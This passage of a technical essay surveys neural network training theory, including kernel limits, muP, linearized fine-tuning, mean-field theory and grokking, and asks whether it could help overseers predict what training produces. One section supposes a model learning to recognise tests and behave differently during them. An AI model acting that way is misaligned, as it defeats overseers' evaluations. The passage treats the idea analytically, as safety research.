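Moving further toward muP soon requires a much shallower or much wider network. At s = 0.5 and the same width, γ = 0.1 allows only 11 layers, and keeping all 96 would require a width of about 920,000.

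The choice of s also determines how to scale a model up. Yaida advises holding γ fixed for tasks that benefit from feature learning. If the width quadruples, keeping γ fixed means quadrupling the depth at s = 0, doubling it at s = 0.5 and leaving it unchanged at s = 1.

### What the derivation leaves out

The formula for γ gives only how the coupling scales. It omits constants that depend on the nonlinear function, the data and the learning rate, so γ = 0.87 might be manageable in one network but not in another. The calculations cover plain perceptrons trained by gradient descent with smooth nonlinear functions. For other architectures, Yaida suggests replacing the width with the number of signals coming into each neuron, as a rule of thumb.

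The mathematics is also incomplete. Perturbation theory works only if the later terms in the expansion shrink as higher powers of γ. Yaida shows explicitly that they do only for networks with one hidden layer, and hopes someone will extend the argument to the deeper networks that the missing limit needs.

Yaida's 2022 paper reports no experiments. It notes that practitioners followed neither the NTK parameterization nor muP systematically, and that nobody had compared the scalings fairly across tasks. Yaida leaves open which scaling is best and doubts that a single one would work best on every problem.

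The paper also doesn't mention safety. Its stated purpose is to help engineers enlarge models without searching for new settings each time. The idea of choosing an intermediate s so that overseers can calculate what a network will learn combines this paper with the argument Roberts and Yaida made in the discussion. This inference is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a network at, say, s = 0.27 performs well or that the expansion predicts its outputs.

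### Linearizing around a pretrained model

The other approach accepts that pretraining may be strongly coupled. A developer pretrains the model in muP or any other way, and then linearizes around the pretrained weights instead of random ones. If fine-tuning stays close to this linear approximation, the formula for the trained network under squared-error loss is the same as before, with the pretrained model's output f_PT as the starting point:

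f(x) = f_PT(x) + K(x,X) K⁻¹ [Y − f_PT(X)]

The kernel K now comes from the slopes of the pretrained model. Its features are fixed during fine-tuning, but they were learned in pretraining rather than set at random, so the approach need not give up feature learning.

Suppose a pretrained model outputs 0.6 and 0.2 on two fine-tuning examples whose labels are 1 and 0. The first output is 0.4 too low and the second is 0.2 too high. Suppose also that the kernel values are the same as in the earlier example, so that a new input receives half of each training point's correction. Fine-tuning then changes the output on the new input by half of 0.4 minus half of 0.2, or 0.1. If the pretrained model gave 0.2 on that input, the fine-tuned model gives 0.3, and the overseer can see that the first example raised the output by 0.2 and the second lowered it by 0.1.

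The overseer gets f_PT(x) by running the pretrained model, and the theory does not explain that number. If pretraining left the model with a harmful tendency, the calculation could show whether the fine-tuning data would remove it on a given input. But the overseer would first have to know which inputs to check.

### How close ordinary fine-tuning comes to linear

Simon and colleagues cite two works as recent evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear. The earlier one, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022), compares fine-tuning with kernel regression using the pretrained model's NTK. The comparison uses RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class.

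They counted a task as showing kernel behavior if it passed three tests:

- Kernel regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linearized model achieved at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning did.
- The kernel changed by a relative distance of less than 2.

Kernel regression consistently matched fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 of those showed kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds behind these counts by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are lenient, since a linear approximation that misses nearly half of the improvement would pass, and an overseer would want much better accuracy.

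Accuracy with 64 examples per class varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Fine-tuned | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| AG News (topic of news stories) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| SNLI (the same, with other sentences) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in missing words, so the researchers turned each task into a sentence with a blank, such as "This is ___" after a film review. Without such a prompt, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning rose to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been about 3.

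Their theory's explanation is that if the prompt makes a task resemble pretraining, a sufficiently wide pretrained model already almost solves it, so fine-tuning only has to make a small change. They prove that training is then linear in the limit of infinite width. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task.

The explanation does not fit every case. The pretrained model was already well above chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel did badly, but near chance on two related tasks where the kernel often did well. Malladi and colleagues call the results on these tasks a mystery.

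On AG News, fine-tuning with Adam, a standard optimizer, did not show kernel behavior. Yet a kernel suited to Adam scored 85.9%, against 86.8% for the fine-tuned model. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate could also solve the task, and that the larger rate that performed best made training more complex. They did not measure this, but if they are right, a developer could keep training linear and lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

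The other work, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), tracks how each training step on one example changes the model's probabilities for other responses. Its approximation is valid for small steps in any network, linear or not, as long as one recalculates the kernel along the way. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland checked that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. That is a weaker property than a constant kernel.

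It is still useful for understanding side effects of training that a safety team would want to anticipate. Ren and Sutherland apply it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Earlier researchers observed that running DPO for too long makes even the preferred responses less likely, and the analysis explains why. It also suggests how fine-tuning can increase some hallucinations, by leading a model to answer one question with facts from the answer to another.

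### Newer evidence from larger models

Work on larger models also finds stability in some respects and change in others. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the NTK while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which each have about 8 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices.

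The kernel's overall size changed during training, but its pattern hardly did. Its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning mainly amplifies features the model already has. In the same line of work, *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check for lazy training on LLaMA-3-8B, in support of a theory about the kernel of the model's output head.

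Training can depart noticeably from linear even at a similarity of 0.99. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a similarity of 1 − ε, training follows the initial kernel at a varying speed, plus an error of at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) times the strongest push that the kernel could give. For ε = 0.01, that is about 14%. Some differences between examples produce only a weak push because the kernel is small in those directions. For these differences, the error could be larger than the effect the overseer is trying to calculate.

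Wang and colleagues used the initial kernel to pick 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 from a specialized field such as medicine or law. Training on the combined set improved Llama3-8B-Instruct by 8.7 points on average, compared with 0.8 for the specialized examples alone. The kernel evidently contains information about which data will help, but part of the gain comes from having more data, since randomly chosen general examples also helped. Ranking examples by usefulness is also easier than predicting a model's answer to within a stated error.

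### Keeping fine-tuning linear on purpose

Since fine-tuning is not always linear, a developer who relied on the linear theory would have to enforce linearity. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) proposes adding a penalty to the loss equal to λ/2 times the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. The paper proves that this penalty caps how far the weights can move, whereas its bound on that distance without the penalty grows with training time. Even with the penalty, its bound on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearized version grows with time, but that bound depends on quantities evaluated near the pretrained weights.

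They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, using SST-2 and CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The gap in the table is the distance between the two models' outputs:

| Penalty λ | CoLA accuracy | CoLA gap | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 1.47 | 91.6% | 2.79 |
| 0.5 | 80.2% | 1.32 | 93.0% | 3.33 |
| 10 | 79.6% | 1.12 | 91.2% | 2.30 |
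| 50 | 74.6% | 1.06 | 89.3% | 1.71 |

Penalties up to λ = 10 reduce accuracy very little, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues emphasize, but at λ = 10 the gap shrank by only 24% on CoLA and 17% on SST-2. At λ = 50 it shrank by 28% on CoLA and 39% on SST-2, while accuracy fell by 5 and 2 points respectively. A weak penalty even widened the gap on SST-2. The penalty makes fine-tuning somewhat more linear, but most of the gap remains even when the penalty is strong enough to reduce accuracy.

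The kernel was quick to compute at this scale. For a set of Yelp reviews, computing it on 32 examples took about 4 minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. A summary number from the kernel predicted which tasks would be harder, but it was less reliable for choosing which parts of the model to train on a given task.

Another method trains only the output layer first, then the whole model. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) attributes the benefit partly to larger output weights. With larger weights, smaller changes in the hidden layers are enough to change the output, so the features change less. Chizat and colleagues' output multiplier makes small networks lazy in the same way.

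Mathematical guarantees for this approach are harder to get than for random networks. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that fine-tuning a wide transformer is close to linear, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. They do not assume, as Malladi and colleagues do, that the pretrained model almost solves the task. But their proof requires pretraining to be lazy too, meaning that the weights stay very close to their random starting values, within a distance that shrinks as the network widens. The theorem therefore does not cover a model that learned its features in muP, which is the case this approach was meant for.

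### What near-linear fine-tuning gives up

The main drawback is that the model cannot acquire new features after pretraining. This matters little when the existing features suffice, as they do for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. On tasks that need new features, the TREC and SNLI results suggest losses of 12 to 15 points, at least with a poor prompt and few examples. A developer could move more of the learning into pretraining, but the theory does not explain that part of training.

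In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses and trains on scores for them. This makes the formula for the fine-tuned model harder to apply, because the formula needs a fixed list of training examples and these examples depend on how training has changed the model so far. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) applies kernel analysis to reinforcement learning and notes that in real models the kernel may change during training.

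*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's method to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that replaces the training responses at every iteration. It uses a simplified model to define a score that can identify harmful tokens (word fragments) before each update. An overseer could use a tool like this to inspect an update in advance, but not to calculate the finished model before training began.

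The safety case for this approach, like that for the intermediate parameterizations, is an inference. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose their penalty to predict performance and save computation, and Wang and colleagues use the kernel to select data. Neither paper proposes combining unrestricted pretraining with deliberately linear fine-tuning so that overseers can calculate what the fine-tuning did. The supporting experiments used models of at most about 8 billion parameters and were mostly small fine-tuning runs on classification tasks.

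## The objection that such networks are predictable because they learn less

The critic in the 2022 discussion disputed the usefulness of Roberts and Yaida's mathematics, not its correctness. A network in the NTK parameterization follows their formula most closely when its depth-to-width ratio is near zero, where it hardly learns features. As the ratio rises, the network learns more and the formula needs more terms. To the critic, this looked like a system "getting more predictive in proportion to how much I'm crippling its learning capabilities". The critic accepted that the parameterization might produce good networks, but only at ratios where the formula is no longer useful.

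An earlier forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, made a similar point about infinitely wide networks, whose features do not change at all. The 2022 version is harder to answer because it also applies to finite networks.

The scaling mostly supports the critic. The effect of feature learning is of order γ and the formula's error is of order γ², so the formula misses a larger share of the feature learning as γ grows. But halving γ halves the feature learning and cuts the error to a quarter, so the error shrinks faster than the feature learning. The small but nonzero ratio that Roberts and Yaida recommend can therefore still work if the task needs only a little feature learning.

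The critic also thought the NTK parameterization was a mistake. A wider network has more parameters, so if it performs worse than a narrower one, we should assume by default that someone scaled it wrongly. Other parameterizations work well with extra width. On this view, Roberts and Yaida had studied how much a bad scaling rule hurts at different depth-to-width ratios, and we can learn little about neural networks in general from that.

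### Which scalings learn features

This second complaint rests on a theorem from *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020). The paper describes a parameterization by how three things scale with the network's width n: a fixed multiplier on each layer's weights, the initial size of the trainable parameters it multiplies, and the learning rate. It excludes parameterizations in which signals grow without bound as the network widens, and those in which training has no effect on the output.

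They prove that at infinite width, every remaining parameterization either changes its hidden features during training or trains as a kernel method with a fixed kernel, but never both. The outcome depends on how much the neurons in the last hidden layer move during training. If they move by about n^(−q), then q = 0 means feature learning and any q above 0 means a fixed kernel. In Yaida's family, q is (1 − s)/2, which is 1/2 for the NTK parameterization and 0 for muP.

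Yang and Hu prove that pretraining with a fixed kernel doesn't help a network learn a new task. In this limit, a pretrained network whose output layer is replaced does no better than one that starts from random weights, even if the developer fine-tunes the whole network. They also trained networks to represent words as lists of numbers. In the NTK limit, the representations of American cities and states stayed essentially random, whereas in muP the two groups separated as the network widened. The near-linear fine-tuning described earlier avoids this problem only because the network can learn features during pretraining.

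The theorem holds depth and the number of training steps fixed while width goes to infinity, so it does not cover Roberts and Yaida's answers. Their networks have finite width, or a depth that grows with width, and such networks learn features in the NTK parameterization too. This answers the claim that the parameterization cannot learn features. Yang and Hu note, however, that a higher-order version of the kernel equation, such as one derived from a Taylor series, cannot be an infinite-width limit in their classification. Roberts and Yaida's equations are of this kind, so at fixed depth the departure from the kernel that they describe fades as the network widens.

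### Deriving muP with two hidden layers

Yang and Hu derive muP from a network simple enough to work out by hand. It has one input x, two hidden layers of n neurons, one output and no nonlinear function:

h₁ = Ux, h₂ = Wh₁, f = Vh₂

Take n = 10,000, x = 1 and a training error e of about 1. In the standard parameterization, the default in common software, the entries of U start at a typical size of 1 and those of W and V at 1/√n, or 0.01. One training step on W with learning rate η gives

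change in h₂ = −ηe (h₁·h₁) V
change in f = −ηe (h₁·h₁)(V·V)

Since h₁·h₁ is about 10,000 and V·V is about 1, the output changes by about 10,000η. To keep that change near 1, η has to be about 1/10,000. Each neuron in the second hidden layer then changes by only about 0.01.

Yang and Hu first divide the output by √n, here 100. This makes both the gradient reaching W and the effect of any change in h₂ on the output 100 times smaller. The learning rate can therefore be 10,000 times larger, or about 1, and each neuron in the second hidden layer changes by about 1.

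The first hidden layer still moves by only about 0.0001 per neuron, because its neurons receive much smaller gradients. To fix this, Yang and Hu write U as √n times a trainable matrix whose entries start √n times smaller. The network computes the same function as before, but each training step now changes U by n times as much. The result is muP:

| Scaling at n = 10,000 | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
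|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| NTK parameterization | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Output divided by √n, learning rate 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| muP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are the typical movement per neuron in one step. In muP, every layer moves as much as it can without diverging as width grows, and Yang and Hu prove that no other parameterization in their classification achieves this for every layer.

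The critic suggested instead that the kernel limit arises because, in the standard parameterization, too little gradient reaches the earlier layers, so a very wide network effectively trains as a single layer. The table supports this for the first hidden layer, whose training changes the output about 10,000 times less than the second hidden layer's does. But training the second hidden layer affects the output as much as training the output layer does, and in the NTK parameterization no hidden layer receives too little gradient. The features there barely change because the adjustment is spread across thousands of neurons, so each needs to change only slightly.

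Even the standard parameterization may be less restrictive than this. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, stays stable even when the outputs grow with width. Developers can then use learning rates above Yang and Hu's limit, and very wide networks still update all their hidden layers. This weakens both the critic's point about layers that learn too little and Roberts and Yaida's argument that a theory of the NTK parameterization describes common practice, which may not lead to a kernel limit.

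### Tuning a small network and training a large one

The critic's practical argument for muP was that a developer can tune a small network, which takes less compute, and use the same settings on a large one. The highest stable learning rate falls as 1/n with width n in the standard parameterization but stays constant in muP. Widening a network from 256 to 8,192 units therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 32 in the standard parameterization. Yang and Hu confirmed both scaling predictions on networks with two hidden layers trained to classify small photographs.

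Simon and colleagues list this kind of transfer as one way theory already helps practitioners. The blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026) also credits Yang's work with extending mean-field scaling to deep networks, after several years when the theory covered only networks with one hidden layer.

The best settings for a small network transfer to a large one only if the two train in the same way. In muP, both learn features to a similar degree. The NTK parameterization also has a constant learning rate, but that is not enough for transfer. At fixed depth, a small network in this parameterization can learn features while a large one barely does, so the best settings for the small network may not suit the large one.

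Roberts and Yaida replied that developers who understand either parameterization can use it to work out how to scale up. Yaida's rule of holding γ fixed answers the critic's objection in principle, but muP is simpler in practice because developers can keep the same number of layers.

Transfer also makes muP networks somewhat predictable, because developers can learn about a large network from experiments on a small one without solving the training equations. So far, though, only tuning choices such as the learning rate transfer, and knowing a good learning rate for the large network doesn't help predict whether it will refuse a dangerous request.

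### Whether extra width should always help

The Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (2024) directly tests the claim that the decline comes from bad scaling. The researchers started with a network of width 64, set up to train identically under NTK scaling and muP, and then widened it. Test loss rose with width under NTK scaling and fell under muP. They call the decline "entirely an artifact of the parameterization".

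However, the researchers kept all other settings fixed, whereas Roberts and Yaida would add depth along with width. By their account, the decline comes from widening the network without also deepening it.

The remedy of holding the ratio of depth to width, L/n, fixed restricts the shape of large networks. A plain network with L layers of width n has about Ln² weights. To get a thousand times as many, a developer using muP can keep the depth and make the network about 32 times wider, while a developer who holds L/n fixed has to make it ten times wider and ten times deeper. Layers run one after another, so the deeper network takes about ten times as many sequential steps to produce an answer.

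### Targets that a network learns in steps

Other theorems identify tasks where a fixed kernel fails no matter how it is tuned. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study a task whose inputs are d random numbers, each +1 or −1. The target depends on only a few of these numbers, and the learner is not given their positions.

Let d = 100, and let the target be a "staircase" built from four of the 100 coordinates:

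z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

If the four values are 1, −1, −1 and 1, for instance, the target is 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2.

A kernel method has to treat all 3,921,225 groups of four coordinates as equally likely to matter. The products of the coordinates in different groups are uncorrelated. With N training examples, the method can only output combinations of N functions, one per example. On average over the possible groups, these functions capture at most N/3,921,225 of the fourth term's variance.

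For 10,000 examples that is 0.26%. The same argument gives at most 6.2% for the third term, which is one of 161,700 candidates. All four terms have the same variance, so on average the kernel method leaves at least 48% of the target unexplained. It needs almost 2 million examples to capture half of the fourth term.

A network that learns features can learn the terms in order. At the start of training, the first term gives a strong signal about which coordinate is z₁, and the hidden weights turn toward it. The second term then makes z₂ easy to find, and so on through the remaining terms. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d, compared with d⁴ for the kernel method. Going from 100 coordinates to 1,000 therefore multiplies the number of examples by about 10 for the network and about 10,000 for the kernel method.

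Abbe and colleagues define a target's leap as the largest number of new coordinates that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A network needs about d^(k−1) examples for a target of leap k, or about d if k is 1. A kernel method needs at least about d^D examples for a target of degree D, whatever its leap.

The table gives these requirements for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last two targets are single-index functions, which depend on the input only through one weighted sum u. Their inputs are normally distributed.

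| Target | Leap | Kernel method | Network that learns features |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 10⁸ | 10² |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 10⁸ | 10² |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ (a parity) | 4 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| u³ | 1 | 10⁶ | 10² |
| u³ − 3u | 3 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |

Feature learning helps most when the simple parts of a task lead to the harder ones. A parity is a product whose sign depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. It has no simpler parts to learn first, so feature learning saves only a factor of d. Subtracting 3u from u³ likewise removes the part of the target that would have revealed the direction early.

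For a target of fixed degree, the kernel method's and the network's requirements are both polynomial in d, but the kernel method's exponent rises with each added term. In a staircase of ten terms, the last term is one of 17 trillion candidates, while the network's requirement still grows only in proportion to d.

The kernel half of this comparison has been proved, but the general rule for networks is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues prove it for a restricted class of targets and for networks with one hidden layer, trained one layer at a time with some technical modifications. Earlier work had covered staircases. The theorems also assume that the inputs are pure noise, whereas the structure in photographs or text may help a kernel a great deal. They therefore show that freezing the features can be an enormous disadvantage, but not how large the disadvantage is on ordinary tasks.

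### Corrections to a kernel that fails

Roberts and Yaida can again reply that these theorems concern fixed kernels, and that the kernel of a finite network changes during training. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, who work on physics-based methods for interpreting networks, argue in *Mean field sequence* (2026) that a small change is not enough. In their view, correction terms help only when the uncorrected theory already performs well, and even with them, learning staircase-like targets requires enormous amounts of data.

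They offer no proof, but the example above suggests why they may be right. With 10,000 examples, the kernel method misses about half of the target. A correction of order 0.01 or 0.1 is too small to make up the difference. A correction of order 1 would be large enough, but at that size the neglected terms matter as much as the correction does.

Another problem is that the formula uses the training errors a network would make with a frozen kernel to calculate how its features change. On a staircase, finding the first coordinate changes what the network can learn next, and its errors soon stop resembling those of a frozen kernel. One could test this by comparing the predictions of Roberts and Yaida's formula with a trained network on a small staircase.

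Vaintrob and Greenspan say the kernel picture handles handwritten digit recognition well. For modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number), they report that kernel methods only memorize examples, at least in the settings researchers have studied, while trained networks can find a general method. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask which regime a real model is in, because different behaviors of one model may need different theories.

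### The learning that matters most for safety

The critic argued that the closer a network gets to the kernel limit, the less it does of the learning that worries safety researchers. For example, an overseer might fear that a model will learn to recognize tests and behave differently during them. To do so, the model would probably have to build a new internal feature from simpler ones, much as the last term of a staircase builds on the earlier ones. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that such behavior has the structure of a staircase. The theory is exact for networks that cannot build new features and approximate for those that build them slightly, but it does not cover those that build them freely.

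The timing of learning may also mislead an overseer. In the kernel regime, the training loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, so it falls fastest at the start and then slows. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a target with four terms, the products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The test error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time the network found the next group of coordinates. The first drop took roughly d steps and the last roughly d⁴, where d is the number of input coordinates. An overseer who expected the smooth curve of the kernel regime could have mistaken any of these plateaus for the end of learning.

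Looking inside the network might not help either. Abbe and colleagues prove that when the target is a single product and training stops well before the end of the plateau, no choice of output weights lets a small network recover more than a tiny part of the target. At that point, the hidden layer has not yet formed anything useful for the task that an overseer could find.

A defender of weak coupling can accept all of this and argue that weak feature learning is an advantage. If the most worrying abilities need strong feature learning, a network that does little of it is less likely to acquire them. But a developer could also get a less capable model by training a smaller one in muP, without needing a solvable theory. Weak coupling is justified only if it makes a network safer than a muP network of equal ability. Roberts and Yaida did not make that comparison, relying instead on their claim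 that good networks already have small ratios.

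## The alternative of solving strongly coupled networks with mean-field theory

Roberts and Yaida would keep networks in the regime their theory can describe. Other theorists would rather extend the theory to the best-performing networks, so that they can calculate without giving up capability. They study very wide networks under mean-field scaling, or muP for deep networks, where the huge number of neurons simplifies the mathematics without stopping feature learning.

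Mean-field theory may still be able to solve a strongly coupled network. Like the two joined springs, such a network may have a solution that no series of corrections can produce.

### The loop between one neuron and all the others

Under mean-field scaling, each neuron in the last hidden layer of a network of width n contributes only about 1/n of the output. Removing one neuron barely affects the others, so a theorist can treat them as a fixed background. This background determines how each neuron behaves, at least statistically, and is itself made up of all the neurons together.

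Vaintrob and Greenspan compare this with a market. Each buyer and seller takes the price as given and can't move it alone, but their decisions together set it. At the equilibrium price, the decisions they make produce that same price.

For a network with one hidden layer, the calculation goes like this:

1. Guess the whole network's output on every input, which also gives its errors.
2. Work out what a single neuron would learn from those errors. Its starting weights are random, so the answer is a distribution of possible weights.
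3. Average the neuron's contribution over that distribution to get the output of a network made of such neurons.
4. If the result differs from the guess, adjust the guess and repeat.

A guess that reproduces itself is called self-consistent, and it describes the trained network. For a fixed background, the neurons are independent. They can still divide up a task, because each responds to the errors the others leave.

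Vaintrob and Greenspan tested the loop on a very wide network with two inputs, one hidden layer and unlimited training data. Each hidden neuron has two incoming weights, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane. After ordinary training, the points formed a clover leaf, whereas in the kernel regime they would have stayed in roughly the round cloud they started in.

They then froze this network and trained 2,048 new neurons against it. Each new neuron started from its own random weights and trained alone, on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. The new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network assembled from them had a similar loss. When Vaintrob and Greenspan instead froze a network closer to the kernel regime, the new neurons did not line up with it, so the match in the main experiment was not automatic.

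The experiment checks a solution but does not find one, since the background came from training the whole network in the usual way. It is also the easiest case, because with more hidden layers the backgrounds of different layers depend on each other.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, wrote down the loop for deep networks and for every moment of training. Their dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) replaces the weights with averages over neurons. For each hidden layer, it tracks a feature kernel

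Φ(x,t; x′,t′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(x,t)) φ(hᵢ(x′,t′))

where hᵢ(x,t) is the sum arriving at neuron i for input x at time t, and φ is the nonlinear function. The feature kernel measures how similarly the layer represents two inputs, possibly at two different times. A gradient kernel G does the same for the signals that travel backward through the network during training and tell each neuron how it affects the output.

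The NTK is the sum over layers of each layer's feature kernel times the next layer's gradient kernel. Because the NTK determines how the outputs change at each moment, the feature and gradient kernels are enough to predict the outputs throughout training. Solving for them requires two more kernels, A and B, which record how the forward and backward signals affect each other through the weights they share.

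At finite width, all these averages vary between random initializations. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the probability of a particular set of kernels is proportional to exp(nS), where n is the width and S depends on the kernels but not on n. A set whose S is 0.01 below the maximum is about 0.37 times as likely as the most likely set at width 100, and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as likely at width 10,000. At infinite width, only the most likely set remains, so the kernels no longer depend on the random seed, though they still change during training, unlike in the lazy limit.

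Each neuron then obeys an equation of its own. With the layer labels left out, it is

h(x,t) = u(x,t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ_x′ [A(x,t; x′,s) + e(x′,s) Φ(x,t; x′,s)] g(x′,s)

The random term u comes from the initial weights, and the previous layer's feature kernel determines the statistics of u. The integral adds up the effects of training so far, where e is the error on training input x′ and g is the neuron's backward signal. γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning, with 0 for lazy training and 1 for muP.

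Bordelon and Pehlevan still solve the equations by simulation, but the neurons they simulate are independent. They start from guessed kernels, draw many random samples of u and its backward counterpart, and run the single-neuron equations for each sample. They then average the results to get new kernels and repeat until the kernels stop changing.

### Where the theory succeeds and the expansion fails

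In one case the loop has a solution that fits on a line. Take a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, and training inputs that are uncorrelated and of equal size. Let y be the overall size of the target. Training then increases the feature kernel in the direction of the target from 1 to

√(1 + γ₀²y²)

With γ₀ = 2 and y = 1, the result is √5, so by the end of training the error shrinks about 2.236 times as fast as it would with a frozen kernel. Expanding the expression in powers of γ₀ fails here, as it did for the springs at g = 2, where the exact answer was also √5.

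The size of the corrections also agrees with the physicists' coupling. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that, to leading order, the NTK changes by a relative amount of order Lγ₀², where L is the depth. This is L/n in the NTK parameterization, where γ₀² is 1/n, and L in muP, where γ₀ is 1. Yaida's formula for the coupling gives the same values.

They compared the methods on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 examples with γ₀ = 1, which is muP's coupling. DMFT followed the true loss curve, while a frozen kernel and the leading correction to it did not. For a nonlinear network with three hidden layers, trained on ten small photographs, DMFT's kernels agreed almost perfectly with those of real networks at widths of about 500 and above.

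### What the equations cost to solve

The kernels are very large because they have an entry for every pair of training examples at every pair of times. Bordelon and Pehlevan compare how the computing resources needed to predict a network's outputs grow under different theories. D is the number of examples and T is the number of training steps. The last column ignores constant factors and sets D, T and the width n all to 1,000.

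| Method | Time grows as | Rough operations |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen kernel | D³ | 10⁹ |
| Kernel with leading corrections | D⁴ | 10¹² |
| Training the network itself | Dn²T | 10¹² |
| Full DMFT | D³T³ | 10¹⁸ |

In this example, solving the theory takes about a million times as much computation as training the network. Each kernel would also have a trillion entries, compared with a million weights in each hidden layer. DMFT takes less compute and memory than the network only when the width is much larger than D times T, which is a million here.

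Weak coupling has an advantage here because the kernel formula and its corrections give the result at the end of training directly, so the computation required does not depend on the number of steps. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) has to compute the whole training history to reach that result.

Versions that need less computation may be possible. Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest averaging over the data, and point to a modified form of gradient descent whose infinite-width theory other researchers have evaluated on all of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their derivation uses physicists' methods and is not fully rigorous, but it gives the same limit that Yang and Hu had found by a different method. It also assumes that the numbers of examples and steps stay fixed while the width grows. Language models train on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer, so the assumption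 fits them poorly.

### Modular addition as a phase transition

For a task with enough symmetry, the whole background can be reduced to a single number. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) show this for modular addition in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. Their aim is to explain grokking, in which a network performs badly on new examples for a long time and then suddenly improves.

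The main calculation is for addition modulo the prime p = 401, so 300 + 200 gives 99. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, each of which squares the weighted sum of its inputs. It trains on all 160,801 pairs of numbers by gradient descent with added random noise and weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Once the statistics of the weights settle, training is equivalent to Bayesian learning, in which the trained network is a random draw from all possible networks, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand and how well it fits the data. Lowering the noise level σ² has a similar effect to adding data.

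Shifting both input numbers only shifts the answer, and symmetries like this one force the network's average error to be a multiple of the target. The background is therefore one number, the fraction e of the target that the network has not yet learned. The loop becomes:

- The value of e determines the distribution of a neuron's weights.
- The weights determine the kernel's strength λ in the direction of the target.
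- The strength determines e, through e = σ²/(λ + σ²).

Rubin and colleagues describe each neuron's weights as a sum of waves over the numbers 0 to 400. Let Φ be the squared amplitude of a wave at one frequency. Up to constant factors, its cost, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, is

p (Φ − ue²Φ² + cΦ³)

The first term is the penalty from weight decay, and the second is the benefit of reducing the network's error, where u grows as the noise falls. The third is an extra penalty that the researchers chose to keep the frequencies separate and the problem solvable. They report similar qualitative results with a more natural penalty.

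With c = 1, for example, every wave has a higher penalty than no wave if ue² is 1, so the weights stay near zero. If ue² is 2, the penalty is pΦ(1 − Φ)², which is zero at both Φ = 0 and Φ = 1. A neuron is then about as likely to carry a strong wave as none, while waves of intermediate strength remain unlikely. Such a jump between two separate states, like that from vapor to liquid, is a first-order phase transition.

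Solving the loop numerically for p = 401 gives three phases:

| Noise σ² | Neurons | Fraction of target not learned |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 0.227 | no strong waves | close to 1 |
| About 0.227 to 0.175 | some carry waves and others do not | falls from 1 to about 0.7 |
| Below about 0.175 | waves dominate | keeps falling |

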